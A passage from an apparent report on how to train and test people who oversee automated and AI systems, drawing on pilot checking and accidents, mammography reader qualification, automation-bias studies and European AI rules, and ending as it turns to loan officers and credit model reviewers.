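An overseer who kept the practice threshold would make much less accurate decisions than the model. Real people would probably adjust somewhat, but they may adjust slowly if nobody tells them which of their overrides were wrong.

The practice threshold is sometimes right for this job. If a missed error is about 19 times as bad as a needless override, the best threshold is zero. An organisation should therefore decide how much worse a missed error is than a needless override before it chooses the mix of practice cases.

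A sensible compromise is to practise in two blocks. In the first, about half the recommendations are wrong, so that overseers see many errors quickly. In the second, errors are about as rare as they will be at work, and overseers learn how many correct recommendations they rejected. None of the experiments above compared this arrangement with any other.

The first training block can probably be short. Two missed alarms were enough to change what Bahner's students did, and Mozannar and colleagues cite a study in which seven hand-picked examples made people better at detecting a model's failures. But the lessons in those studies were simple, and overseers of a model that fails in several ways will need examples of each.

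### A sample syllabus

This syllabus is for people who already know the subject. It assumes a model that is right 95% of the time and has four known failure patterns, at least one of which is a failure to flag a problem. All practice cases are closed and have known outcomes.

| Step | What the overseer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work without the model | Decides 40 cases unaided, to show how accurate they are alone | Judgment. Bahner's students began with manual work, but no group skipped it |
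| 2. Learn about the model | Spends an hour on what information the model receives, what it lacks and how accurate it is | Judgment. None of the trials of general lessons had an untrained group |
| 3. Hear a warning | Learns how people follow wrong advice and overlook what a model fails to flag, with examples of both | Evidence from one experiment with students, for wrong advice only |
| 4. Study failure patterns | Studies examples of three of the four patterns, writes a rule for each, then compares it with the trainer's | Mixed evidence: a gain on one task and none on another |
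| 5. Practise with many errors | Decides 48 cases, 24 of them wrong, with six errors from each pattern | Evidence from small experiments that practice helps and must cover each kind of failure. The numbers are judgment |
| 6. Practise with few errors | Decides 200 cases, ten of them wrong, at unpredictable points | Judgment, supported by the threshold calculation |
| 7. Take a test | Reviews a new set of cases with seeded errors | Judgment. The test measures the result of training and is not there to teach |

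The trainer gives feedback after every case in step 5, while the overseer still remembers the evidence. In step 6, the trainer waits until the end to give feedback, because nobody will confirm each answer immediately at work. This timing is also a matter of judgment.

In step 5, some of the 24 correct recommendations should closely resemble the wrong ones. If every night-time image in the set has a wrong recommendation, overseers may learn to reject all recommendations on night-time images. Mozannar and colleagues used such contrasting cases to define their rules, but did not test how much the contrasts helped. The fourth pattern, which step 4 leaves out, tests whether overseers can find an error nobody has described to them. The trainer should explain that pattern before step 6.

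Underreliance should show up in step 6. An overseer who correctly replaces five of the ten errors but also overturns five of the 190 right recommendations leaves accuracy unchanged. An overseer who overturns 20 right ones needs more practice at the realistic error rate, and seeing more examples of the model's mistakes could make the problem worse. Ten errors are too few to grade anyone's ability to catch them, so that ability is tested separately.

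At two minutes a case, the practice in steps 1, 5 and 6 would take just under ten hours. An organisation with less time should shorten step 2 first. If it cannot train everyone at once, it could start with its least experienced overseers. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable to automation bias, and the least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did worst when given wrong suggestions. Experienced overseers need the practice too, since wrong suggestions also misled the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

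Some of this syllabus rests on judgment, which an organisation with enough overseers can test. It can choose at random who trains this month and who trains next month, give both groups the same seeded-error test before the second group starts, and compare how many wrong and right recommendations each group overrides. None of the physician trials made this comparison, which would add little to the cost of the training.

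## Aviation: licensing and checking pilots who supervise automation

Airlines train the pilots who oversee their automation, and regulators require those pilots to prove their skill repeatedly. An airliner's autopilot steers the aircraft along a route that the pilots have programmed into the flight management system. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimate that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports this figure but adds that no industry-wide analysis confirms it. By that estimate, pilots are overseers for most of a flight. Unlike a model's diagnosis, which has no effect until a doctor accepts it, an autopilot acts unless someone stops it, so a pilot who isn't paying attention in effect accepts everything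 it does.

### What a pilot must show

The table gives the main requirements for airline pilots in US federal aviation regulations and in the European Union's rules on aircrew and air operations.

| Requirement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Airline transport pilot certificate, normally after 1,500 hours of flying, for captains and first officers | Airline transport pilot licence, after 1,500 hours, for captains. First officers can start with fewer |
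| Type rating | For the aircraft flown, with no expiry date | For the aircraft flown, renewed every year |
| Simulator check | Captains: a check every 12 months, and a check or simulator training every 6. First officers: a check or simulator training every 12 months | Every 6 months |
| Line check | Captains: every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| Recent flying | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days | Three take-offs, approaches and landings in the past 90 days |

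US airlines can also ask the FAA to approve a programme with different intervals, and many large ones have done so.

A type rating permits a pilot to fly one type of aircraft, so a Boeing 737 pilot who wants to fly an Airbus A320 must take another course and pass another test. In the simulator check, an examiner sets up failures that would be too dangerous to practise in the air, such as an engine failure during take-off. In the line check, an examiner watches the pilot on an ordinary flight. Together, the checks cover both what pilots can do and what they do at work, as tests and projected threats do for airport screeners.

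One simulator check is weak evidence of competence. If it contains five simulated failures, a pilot who mishandles one in five on average would still handle them all correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). Two such checks a year for three years would contain 30 failures, and the same pilot would handle all of them correctly only about once in 800 times. An organisation that copies these checks should therefore keep each person's results and combine them across checks.

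### The pilot who monitors

Airliners have two pilots at the controls. At any moment one is the pilot flying, even when the autopilot is on, and the other is the pilot monitoring. The industry used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying". The FAA began to favour the new term in 2003 because it thought a title should describe what a pilot does, according to ACT ARC, a committee that advises the agency on airline training.

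US rules require the second pilot to monitor, and the FAA's non-binding circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) describes how. Both pilots should know where the aircraft is and where it ought to be, and both should be able to fly it by hand. The monitoring pilot predicts what the aircraft will do next, checks the prediction against the instruments, and acts on any difference. This resembles a review in which the overseer forms a view before seeing the model's recommendation, except that the pilot has to keep forming new views throughout the flight.

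The circular also sets out how the monitoring pilot should object, first by pointing out the deviation, then by suggesting what to do, and finally by taking the controls if necessary. For example, if the aircraft is too high on its approach, the monitoring pilot says so. If the pilot flying ignores two such challenges, the monitoring pilot announces "I have control" and abandons the landing. An airline that adopts this rule decides in advance when a first officer may overrule a captain, so the first officer does not have to decide this in an emergency.

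A pilot monitoring the automation does not always need to override it. In one of the circular's examples, an aircraft is sinking below its path and losing speed. The automation detects wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and starts to guide the escape, and the pilot rightly leaves it alone.

### Colgan 3407 and Air France 447

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. Its speed fell, and neither pilot reacted until the control column shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The correct response is to lower the nose, but the captain raised it. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

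The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Colgan's training had not prepared the crew for an unexpected stall or taught them to recover from a full one. It also found that the pilots had failed to monitor their speed. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the NTSB concluded that pilots needed specific training in active monitoring, which Colgan's cockpit teamwork course had not provided. Cockpit design played a smaller part. The instruments showed the speed falling, but no sound drew attention to it before the stall warning.

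Less than four months later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

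The French investigators found that the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The aircraft's stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the computers then treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

US lawmakers responded to the Colgan crash by raising the flight experience required of first officers from 250 hours to 1,500 in most cases. This rule would not have excluded either Colgan pilot, since both had more than 2,000 hours. A separate FAA rule of November 2013 addressed the cause more directly by requiring simulator training in recovering from full stalls and from upsets, in which an aircraft pitches or rolls far outside its normal range. The training also had to cover flying by hand at low speed and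 coping with unreliable speed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply, ten years after the accidents. In Europe, since December 2019, new airline pilots have had to take an upset recovery course that includes at least three hours in an aeroplane.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Because the MAX shared a type rating with older 737s, pilots of those aircraft could move to it after a short computer-based course, without a simulator session. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

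Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the effects of an MCAS failure as a familiar fault and switch off the motor that moved the tail. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered all the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure. In the second crash, the Ethiopian crew switched off the motor but could not then move the tail by hand, probably because the aircraft was flying too fast.

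The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time the sensors indicate a possible stall, and cannot overpower the pilot. Every MAX pilot also had to train in a simulator, which included practising how to recover when the tail motor runs on its own and the crew has to turn the trim wheel by hand.

| Accident | Missing knowledge | Missing practice | Bad design |
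|---|---|---|---|
| Colgan 3407 | Probably minor, since both pilots had training in stall warnings | Full and unexpected stalls, and active monitoring | No separate sound for low speed |
| Air France 447 | The crew did not recognise the stall | Flying by hand at high altitude without reliable speeds | Sensors that iced up, and a stall warning that stopped during the stall |
| 737 MAX | Before the first crash, pilots did not know that MCAS existed | No simulator session on an MCAS failure | One sensor, repeated activation and a hard recovery |

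More training would have been a reasonable response to the Colgan crash, but it would not have been enough for the MAX, because the design gave even a competent crew too little chance to recover. The MAX pilots were also not to blame for what they did not know. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had misled the FAA officials who decided what MAX pilots had to learn. An organisation that buys a model depends on its supplier in the same way, and a test based on the supplier's list of failures will miss any that the supplier left out.

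### Skills the checks did not measure

By 2016, US airlines had decades of experience in checking pilots, yet few taught or tested monitoring well. The DOT Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans it reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess the skill except by listening for the remarks pilots must make aloud at certain points. More than 20 years earlier, an NTSB study had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents.

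The auditors found similar gaps in manual flying. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. None of the training programmes stated how long pilots had to practise flying by hand. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot "as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the risk of a mistake. A pilot could pass the check that way without showing whether they could fly manually.

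The auditors asked the FAA for measures of monitoring that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots. Experts had suggested some, such as whether a pilot notices a change in the autopilot's settings or a drift from the planned path. If an examiner made such a change on purpose, it would be a seeded error. The FAA refused to base training on measures but agreed to define the monitoring pilot's duties, which it did in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017).

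In its 2022 circular, the FAA goes further, recommending that airlines train and check pilots on monitoring, managing their attention and knowing when to intervene. It tells instructors to assess monitoring but gives no score or pass mark, so the gap the auditors identified is only partly closed.

The circular also tries to make checks of manual flying harder to rehearse. The FAA notes that pilots know many of the standard exercises in advance, so these may not reveal their true skill. It recommends adding unexpected events and continuing each exercise to its natural end. For instance, if the motor that trims the tail runs uncontrollably, the pilot should have to diagnose the fault, work through the checklist and land the damaged aircraft. The examiner can then assess whether the pilot can land the aircraft as well as stabilize it.

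The FAA still lists the circular as active. *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/002/R* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers a more recent update to European rules on training, testing and checking pilots.

### Choosing scenarios from evidence

The traditional check repeats a fixed list of manoeuvres, many of which date from the early jets. In evidence-based training, an airline uses accident reports, flight recordings and the results of earlier training to choose scenarios. If recordings show that crews often approach a particular airport too fast, the next simulator session can include that approach.

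European airlines have been able to replace the six-monthly checks with a full programme of this kind since 2021. Each session begins with a realistic flight, on which an instructor grades the pilots. They then practise manoeuvres and work through further scenarios. Pilots receive grades for nine competencies, including manual flying, use of automation, decision-making and situational awareness, rather than a pass or fail for each manoeuvre. Anyone below the minimum in any competency must retrain before flying passengers again. Because the grades depend on instructors' judgment, airlines must also check that different instructors grade the same performance alike.

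Some evidence supports making the scenarios less predictable. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study that gave pilots abnormal events both in the scripted form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. The study found that responses learned from the script may not carry over to real flights. But an airline that chooses scenarios from its data cannot pick a failure that is not yet in its records, such as an MCAS failure before October 2018.

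There is also no good evidence of how much the whole system of checks contributes to safety. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 article by clinicians and airline safety staff, report that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade. But aircraft, engines and air traffic control improved over the same period, so the checks account for only an unknown share of the decline.

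### European proposals on AI

In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026, it published a draft of further guidance that extends to advanced automation, where the responsible person may be elsewhere or absent. It took comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, AI helps a person gather information or decide. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It expects a system's developer to describe a workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerts, and how the person can override the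 system and recover from a failure. It suggests that regulators ask whether this role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

Under one of EASA's principles, an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The safety of the work would then depend on that person's checks, which gives organisations a reason to measure their overseers' performance. Experiments on second opinions suggest that a reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may not be usefully independent.

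Under the proposals, certified systems may not learn while in use, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article that quotes the agency. Developers must train them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled and documented process. Slides the agency presented at ICAO, the United Nations aviation body, list the risk of deskilling and a duty to adapt training to AI among the topics its guidance covers.

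The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants firmer limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose workings nobody can trace are unsuitable for safety-critical use. The agency plans a second proposal to connect its general requirements to existing aviation rules. Any new test for pilots who work with AI would presumably appear in that proposal or later.

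### What other fields can copy

Aviation's most useful lesson may be to write down where a system stops being reliable. Ong and colleagues give the example of automatic landing, which pilots may not use when the crosswind exceeds a certified limit. A hospital could likewise bar a model from cases it was never tested on, such as scans of children. The reviewer then does not have to spot those cases, as long as the software or procedure identifies them reliably.

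When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, their rule is to switch to a simpler mode or turn it off, and to stay in manual control until they understand the situation again. A loan officer who cannot make sense of a model's recommendation could likewise assess the application from the file. This works only if the officer still has the skill and time to do so unaided.

Many organisations can copy aviation's use of simulators without buying an expensive machine. Airlines need one to reproduce the feel of an aircraft, but many overseers work at a screen, and closed cases on the same screen can be almost identical to real work. Organisations can also test overseers with surprises, as aviation does with pilots. Ong and colleagues propose checking whether clinicians can still work safely by giving them scenarios in which the AI fails and by temporarily removing the AI without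 warning.

Licensing AI reviewers the way pilots are rated for an aircraft type would mean approving them for a particular model rather than for AI in general. This can go wrong, as it did with the 737 MAX, whose pilots had a valid rating but needed only a short course to fly it because it was considered close enough to older 737s. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and a supplier that wants to avoid the cost of retraining has a reason to play them down.

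Protected time is harder to copy because it costs more. Ong and colleagues put the European requirement at 48 simulator hours every three years, or 16 a year. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year therefore spends about one hour in the simulator for every 50 in the air. At the same ratio, someone who reviews a model's recommendations for 1,600 hours a year would get 32 hours of practice and testing. There is no evidence that this is the right amount for other jobs, but it is a reasonable comparison for an annual online module.

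### Models that change every month

An aircraft's design changes slowly, so a pilot who passed a check in March will usually fly much the same machine in August. But suppliers may update a model every month. An overseer checked twice a year would then work with 12 versions and be tested on only two. A new version can be more accurate overall and still make a kind of error that the old one never made.

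The simplest answer is to ban unapproved changes, as the European proposals would for certified aviation systems. A bank or hospital that uses a model over the internet can do this only if its contract lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one. Otherwise it has to match the retraining to the change. US aviation regulators already do this for new variants of an aircraft, with five levels of training that range from reading about the differences to a full course for a new type. A simpler version might work for models.

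| What tests of the new version show | What the overseer does before using it |
|---|---|
| The same kinds of error, about as often | Reads a short notice |
| A new kind of error, or an old one that has become more common | Practises on cases of that kind |
| A new task, new inputs or a new way to override | Takes the full test again |

No study has tested this suggested scheme. It requires the organisation to run each new version on closed cases before release.

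### Errors that trigger no alarm

When an engine fails, warnings sound and the aircraft handles differently. Ong and colleagues contrast older aviation automation, which fails in defined ways and triggers standard alerts, with generative AI, which can give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. A pilot who performs perfectly when an alarm sounds has shown how well they respond to a known problem, whereas a person reviewing a language model's advice mainly needs to discover that there is a problem.

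Aviation has silent errors too, and it handles them less well. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 believed the automation was controlling their speed when it was not, and crashed short of the runway in San Francisco. The FAA cites a report on mistakes in entering data or using automated systems, which found that pilots failed to notice 44% of the errors in its sample. Such errors resemble those of a diagnostic or lending model more than an engine failure does, and catching them takes the monitoring skill that US airlines were neglecting in 2016.

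The FAA's main remedy is the reasonableness check, in which pilots compare a computed figure with a rule of thumb before they use it. At the gate, they have time to look up a doubtful figure in other sources. Shortly before the descent, they might instead choose a simpler, more cautious option. A pharmacist makes a similar check when rejecting a dose ten times too high. The check is quick and needs no knowledge of how the system works, but it is designed to catch gross errors. It will not help a radiologist whose model has overlooked a small cancer, because "nothing found" is a reasonable result for most patients.

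## Medicine: qualifying clinicians who review model output

Medicine has no equivalent of a pilot's type rating for clinicians who review a model's output. A licence lets a doctor practise, and a specialty board certifies that the doctor can work in a field such as radiology. Both are evidence of subject knowledge, but neither shows whether the doctor knows where a particular model fails or would notice when it does. The closest equivalent to an overseer's licence is the qualification for reading mammograms. It covers one narrow task that the reader performs hundreds or thousands of times a year, with results that eventually become known.

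### Mammography readers in the United States

US federal rules set a minimum standard for every physician who interprets mammograms. The table gives the main requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards*, as they stood in July 2026.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before reading alone | A state medical licence; certification in a suitable specialty, or at least three months' training; 60 hours of education in mammography; 240 examinations read under supervision within six months |
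| To stay qualified | 960 examinations every 24 months and 15 education credits every 36 months |
| Before using a new type of mammography | Eight hours of training in it |
| After reading too few examinations | Up to 240 supervised examinations before reading alone again |

Apart from the licence and the certificate, these requirements are for set numbers of hours and cases, and none is a scored test of reading mammograms. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the rules in the Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that there was no national standard or continuing competency test for reading mammograms, and offered training and experience as minimum standards. Clinics must also audit their results, which can reveal a weak reader, but readers do not have to reach a particular score.

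The US reading minimum works out at 480 examinations a year. European standards go as high as 5,000, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), which is also the British minimum. Readers in England find about 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened. At that rate, if a model misses one cancer in ten, a reader at the British minimum would encounter about four missed cancers a year. A reader at the US minimum would encounter one every two or three years, which is too few to learn from and far too few to judge the reader by.

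### Test sets in British breast screening

The British programme adds a scored test. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (England, September 2024) requires radiologists in the screening programme to take part in external quality assurance and to compare the results with their real-life figures every year. At their annual appraisal, they discuss how many women they recalled, how many cancers they found, and how many they missed but another reader caught.

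The test is called PERFORMS. Screening centres send in difficult cases, a panel of expert radiologists reviews them, and each reader works through a set of 60, about a third of which are cancers. Readers learn immediately how their decisions compare with the panel's, and later how their results compare with those of other readers across the country. The organisers follow up with anyone who scores far below the rest, for example by reviewing their practice or offering more training. They discourage trainees from taking part because the cases are deliberately hard, and offer trainee radiographers a separate scheme that checks a minimum standard.

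Test scores predict real performance, but weakly. Among 452 readers in England, the 56 who had scored far below the rest on at least one test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the others. Across all readers, the correlation between cancer detection in the test and in real screening was 0.18, so test results explained about 3% of the variation in real detection. The correlation is low partly because the real detection rates are unreliable. Someone who read 4,500 cases over the three years of the comparison would have found about 35 cancers, and chance alone would move that reader's rate by about 1.3 per 1,000 in either direction. The spread between readers was not much larger, at 1.55. The low correlation is therefore a poor reason to drop the test, though it does mean that a single score is weak grounds for dismissing anyone.

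Neither the US rules nor the published description of PERFORMS includes cases shown with a model's suggestion. In Britain this is understandable, because the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on screening and symptomatic breast imaging* (2025) does not recommend diagnostic AI in screening except in a trial or evaluation. One trial, EDITH, is due to include 660,000 women over four years. According to the University of Warwick, a human expert will read every image and human arbitration will settle the final decisions. If the screening programme adopts AI afterwards, it will need to know how well its readers catch the AI's mistakes, and PERFORMS would be an obvious place to test them. The University of Nottingham runs PERFORMS, and the experiment by Taib and colleagues there is already close to a prototype of such a test.

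### Does seniority protect against wrong advice?

Without such a test, a hospital may assume that its senior staff will catch the model's errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) compared ten radiology residents in their first three years of training with ten in their fourth or fifth year who had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

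Each resident read 15 invented cases, each with a written report of a mammogram or ultrasound. ChatGPT drafted the cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the right answers. Each case also gave an "AI estimated malignancy risk". In about half the cases, the researchers deliberately made this estimate wrong, typically by about 40 percentage points. Residents chose a category on the BI-RADS scale and then a next step, such as ordering a biopsy or sending the woman back to annual screening.

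| Residents | Right next step, correct estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate | Right category, correct estimate | Right category, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 88.0% | 85.3% |

The early-stage residents did worst on malignant cases, where they chose the right next step 92% of the time with a correct estimate and 48% with a wrong one. Advanced residents' choices hardly changed, and their median confidence in wrong estimates was one out of five, compared with three among early-stage residents.

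This is encouraging but limited evidence for seniority. The study had only ten advanced residents, so its results don't rule out a fall of up to 11 points in their accuracy. All ten had both more years of training and the breast rotation, so the study cannot show which of the two protected them. Like Dratsch's experiment, it had no condition without AI, so the juniors' fall may overstate the harm done by wrong estimates.

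The written reports probably made the task easier for the seniors, because somebody had already found and described the abnormality. A resident only had to notice that the description did not fit the estimate. In the studies by Dratsch and Taib, participants had to read the mammograms themselves, and wrong advice misled even the veterans. Seniority seems to protect people from wrong advice when the contrary evidence is in front of them, but much less when they have to find it.

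A test that scored only whether residents chose the right category could pass some who then act on wrong advice. In cases where the AI's estimate was wrong but residents had chosen the right category, they still followed the estimate in choosing the next step 19.4% of the time, even though they had recognised what the findings meant.

### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

US law relies on clinicians to review some software's recommendations, even where nobody has tested that review. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images and must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily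 on the software. A program that suggests a drug from a patient's records might qualify, but one that reads mammograms could not, even if it explained its recommendations well.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". This assumes they have the time and knowledge. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and the software makes three recommendations for each, spending two minutes checking each recommendation would take two hours. AI does not necessarily free that time. In a 2024 census cited in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), 37% of British radiology departments reported that AI had increased their workload, and 56% that it had made no difference.

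Knowledge is the harder problem, because a doctor who reviews the basis of a recommendation can see whether the stated facts match the patient, but not how often the model is wrong about such patients. In an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings. That software would not have been exempt, but a program that works from patient records can also fail in ways a doctor can't see, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. Explanations may not help, as Jabbour's experiment with heatmaps and a biased model showed.

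The exemption also relies most on the clinician where there is least other protection. The FDA does not review exempt software as a device before it reaches the hospital, and the law sets no standard of competence for the person who is supposed to check it. A developer could directly test the assumption that clinicians can check the software by giving typical users a seeded-error test, with only as much time as they would have at work.

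### What hospitals and colleges ask of staff

The most specific advice for hospitals comes from *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, which the Royal College of Radiologists published in March 2026. It calls training before deployment essential for all staff. The supplier should tell them which patients the model suits, what it is meant to detect and where it tends to go wrong, such as on lung nodules next to the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. Staff should also learn when to question or override the model. Ideally, they would practise overriding incorrect results in a simulation.

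This is close to the practice with errors that helped Bahner's students. But it is only a recommendation and has no pass mark, so a department could follow it by running a workshop and recording attendance.

Hospitals in the European Union that use high-risk AI will also have to meet the AI Act's competence requirement once it applies. In *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) conclude that hospitals should start teaching staff about AI without delay. They cite a study for the EU in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Medical schools are also adding lessons on AI. Price expects these lessons to improve doctors' general knowledge but not to remove automation bias. Qazi's trial of AI-trained physicians also suggests that training does not remove this bias.

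| Source | What it asks for | What a certificate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Federal Regulations, text of July 2026 | Hours of education and a number of cases read | Attendance and experience |
| *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, September 2024 | Test sets, compared each year with real results | Performance without a model |
| Royal College of Radiologists, March 2026 | Training on the model, ideally with practice in overriding it | Attendance, unless the department scores the practice |
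| EU AI Act, Article 26(2), not yet in application | Competence, training and authority | Not specified |

A clinician could meet every requirement in the table without anyone having measured whether they catch a model's errors.

Since October 2024, regulations have required British hospitals to list the software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the version in use and the year they installed it. A hospital could add to this list the names of staff who have passed a test on that version.

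### How far to rely on clinicians

According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Review is useful because a doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and consider facts the model never received. Bedside clinicians may also be the first to notice that a model approved on data from elsewhere does not suit the local patients. In Taib's study, the readers dismissed more false alarms with the tool than without it.

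Critics reply that regulators have made clinicians responsible for a kind of checking that people do badly. A brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, says doctors are changing from decision-makers into reviewers of AI output. This role assumes they will review effectively and consistently, an assumption that, according to the brief, "does not always hold true". One reason it gives is that people watch a reliable system less closely.

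Toro-Tobon and colleagues add that overriding an AI tool can burden the doctor more than accepting its answer. In their example, an endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, but the tool flags it as probably cancer. A doctor who accepts the tool's answer sends the patient for a biopsy that may be unnecessary. A doctor who overrides it has to reassure the patient, write a justification, and risk being sued if the tool was right. In signal detection terms, these burdens raise the doctor's threshold for overriding without making the doctor worse at recognising errors, so more training would not solve the problem.

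The critics disagree about the remedy. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against depending on clinicians' vigilance but propose design changes that would make it work better. Price goes further. In the short term, he wants hospitals to give clinicians a clear, limited role, with training and support. In the long term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test how AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that it is safe even where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of its output.

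Price's proposal is attractive because a few experts with enough time may find more errors than thousands of hurried doctors. But random audits are bad at finding rare errors. If a model makes a fatal recommendation once in 10,000 cases, experts would have to examine about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and they would see it only after the patient had been exposed to it. Tests would also have to cover many hospitals, including ones like those that will use the model, because the pneumonia algorithm would have passed a test at the hospital where it was trained.

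The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A hospital needs to know how accurate the model is on its own, which Price's tests would measure, before it can decide how much to ask of its clinicians. If the model were safe on its own, the hospital could ask less of them. If not, it would know which errors they had to catch and could test whether they did. In its January 2026 position, the Royal College of Radiologists similarly calls for stronger evidence the more autonomous a tool is and the more it could affect patients.

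### What a credible qualification would test

A qualification for clinicians who review a model's output should first test them without the model, because a clinician who cannot find a cancer alone is unlikely to find one the model has missed. Repeating this test every year or two would also show whether their unaided skill was fading, as it may have among endoscopists who used AI.

The clinician would then work with the model they will use on the job, on cases that include its past errors. The examiner would score missed problems, false alarms and wrongly rejected advice separately, and would score the decision about the patient as well as the reading. The time limit should match the job, because a reader who catches every error in ten minutes a case may not be able to do so in half a minute. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that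 Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds over a case with no prompts and 34 seconds over one with four or more.

Taib's set of 60 cases is a useful template but too small to grade one person, because it included only 14 cancers that the tool had missed. If one reader's detection rate on those cancers fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, as the median rate did, the fall would be less than twice its standard error of about 18 percentage points. Combining three sets of that size would reduce the standard error to about 10 points, enough to identify a reader whom the tool was clearly misleading.

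Some test cases should fall outside the model's approved use, such as a child's X-ray given to a model approved only for adults. The clinician should disregard the model's recommendation and report the problem, even if it happens to be correct.

It is probably unfair to expect an individual clinician to notice that a model has slowly become less accurate. Few of Schlicker's participants noticed even a rapid collapse. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook changes after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represent its own patients. Like a pilot's type rating, the clinician's certificate should therefore be for a particular model, and it should name the version.

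A test cannot recreate the position of an endocrinologist who must justify an override in writing and may have to defend it in court. A clinician could catch every planted error in an examination and still, in practice, order an unnecessary biopsy that the model recommended. To find out whether this happens, the hospital would have to look at real cases in which clinicians privately disagreed with the model. It can identify those cases only if clinicians record their own view before they see the model's.

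## Credit: qualifying loan officers and model reviewers

Banks divide oversight of credit models between loan officers and model reviewers, whom they often call validators. A loan officer reviews one application at a time and can accept or override the model's recommendation, but banks do not rely on loan officers to notice that a model is slowly getting worse. A model reviewer examines the scoring model itself and can press for changes or limits on its use.

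Loan officers and model reviewers need different skills because some errors show up only across many loans. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a technology-based lender, found that among borrowers paying the same interest rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than White borrowers. The lender's risk score ignored sex and race, so it slightly overstated the risk of lending to women and understated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

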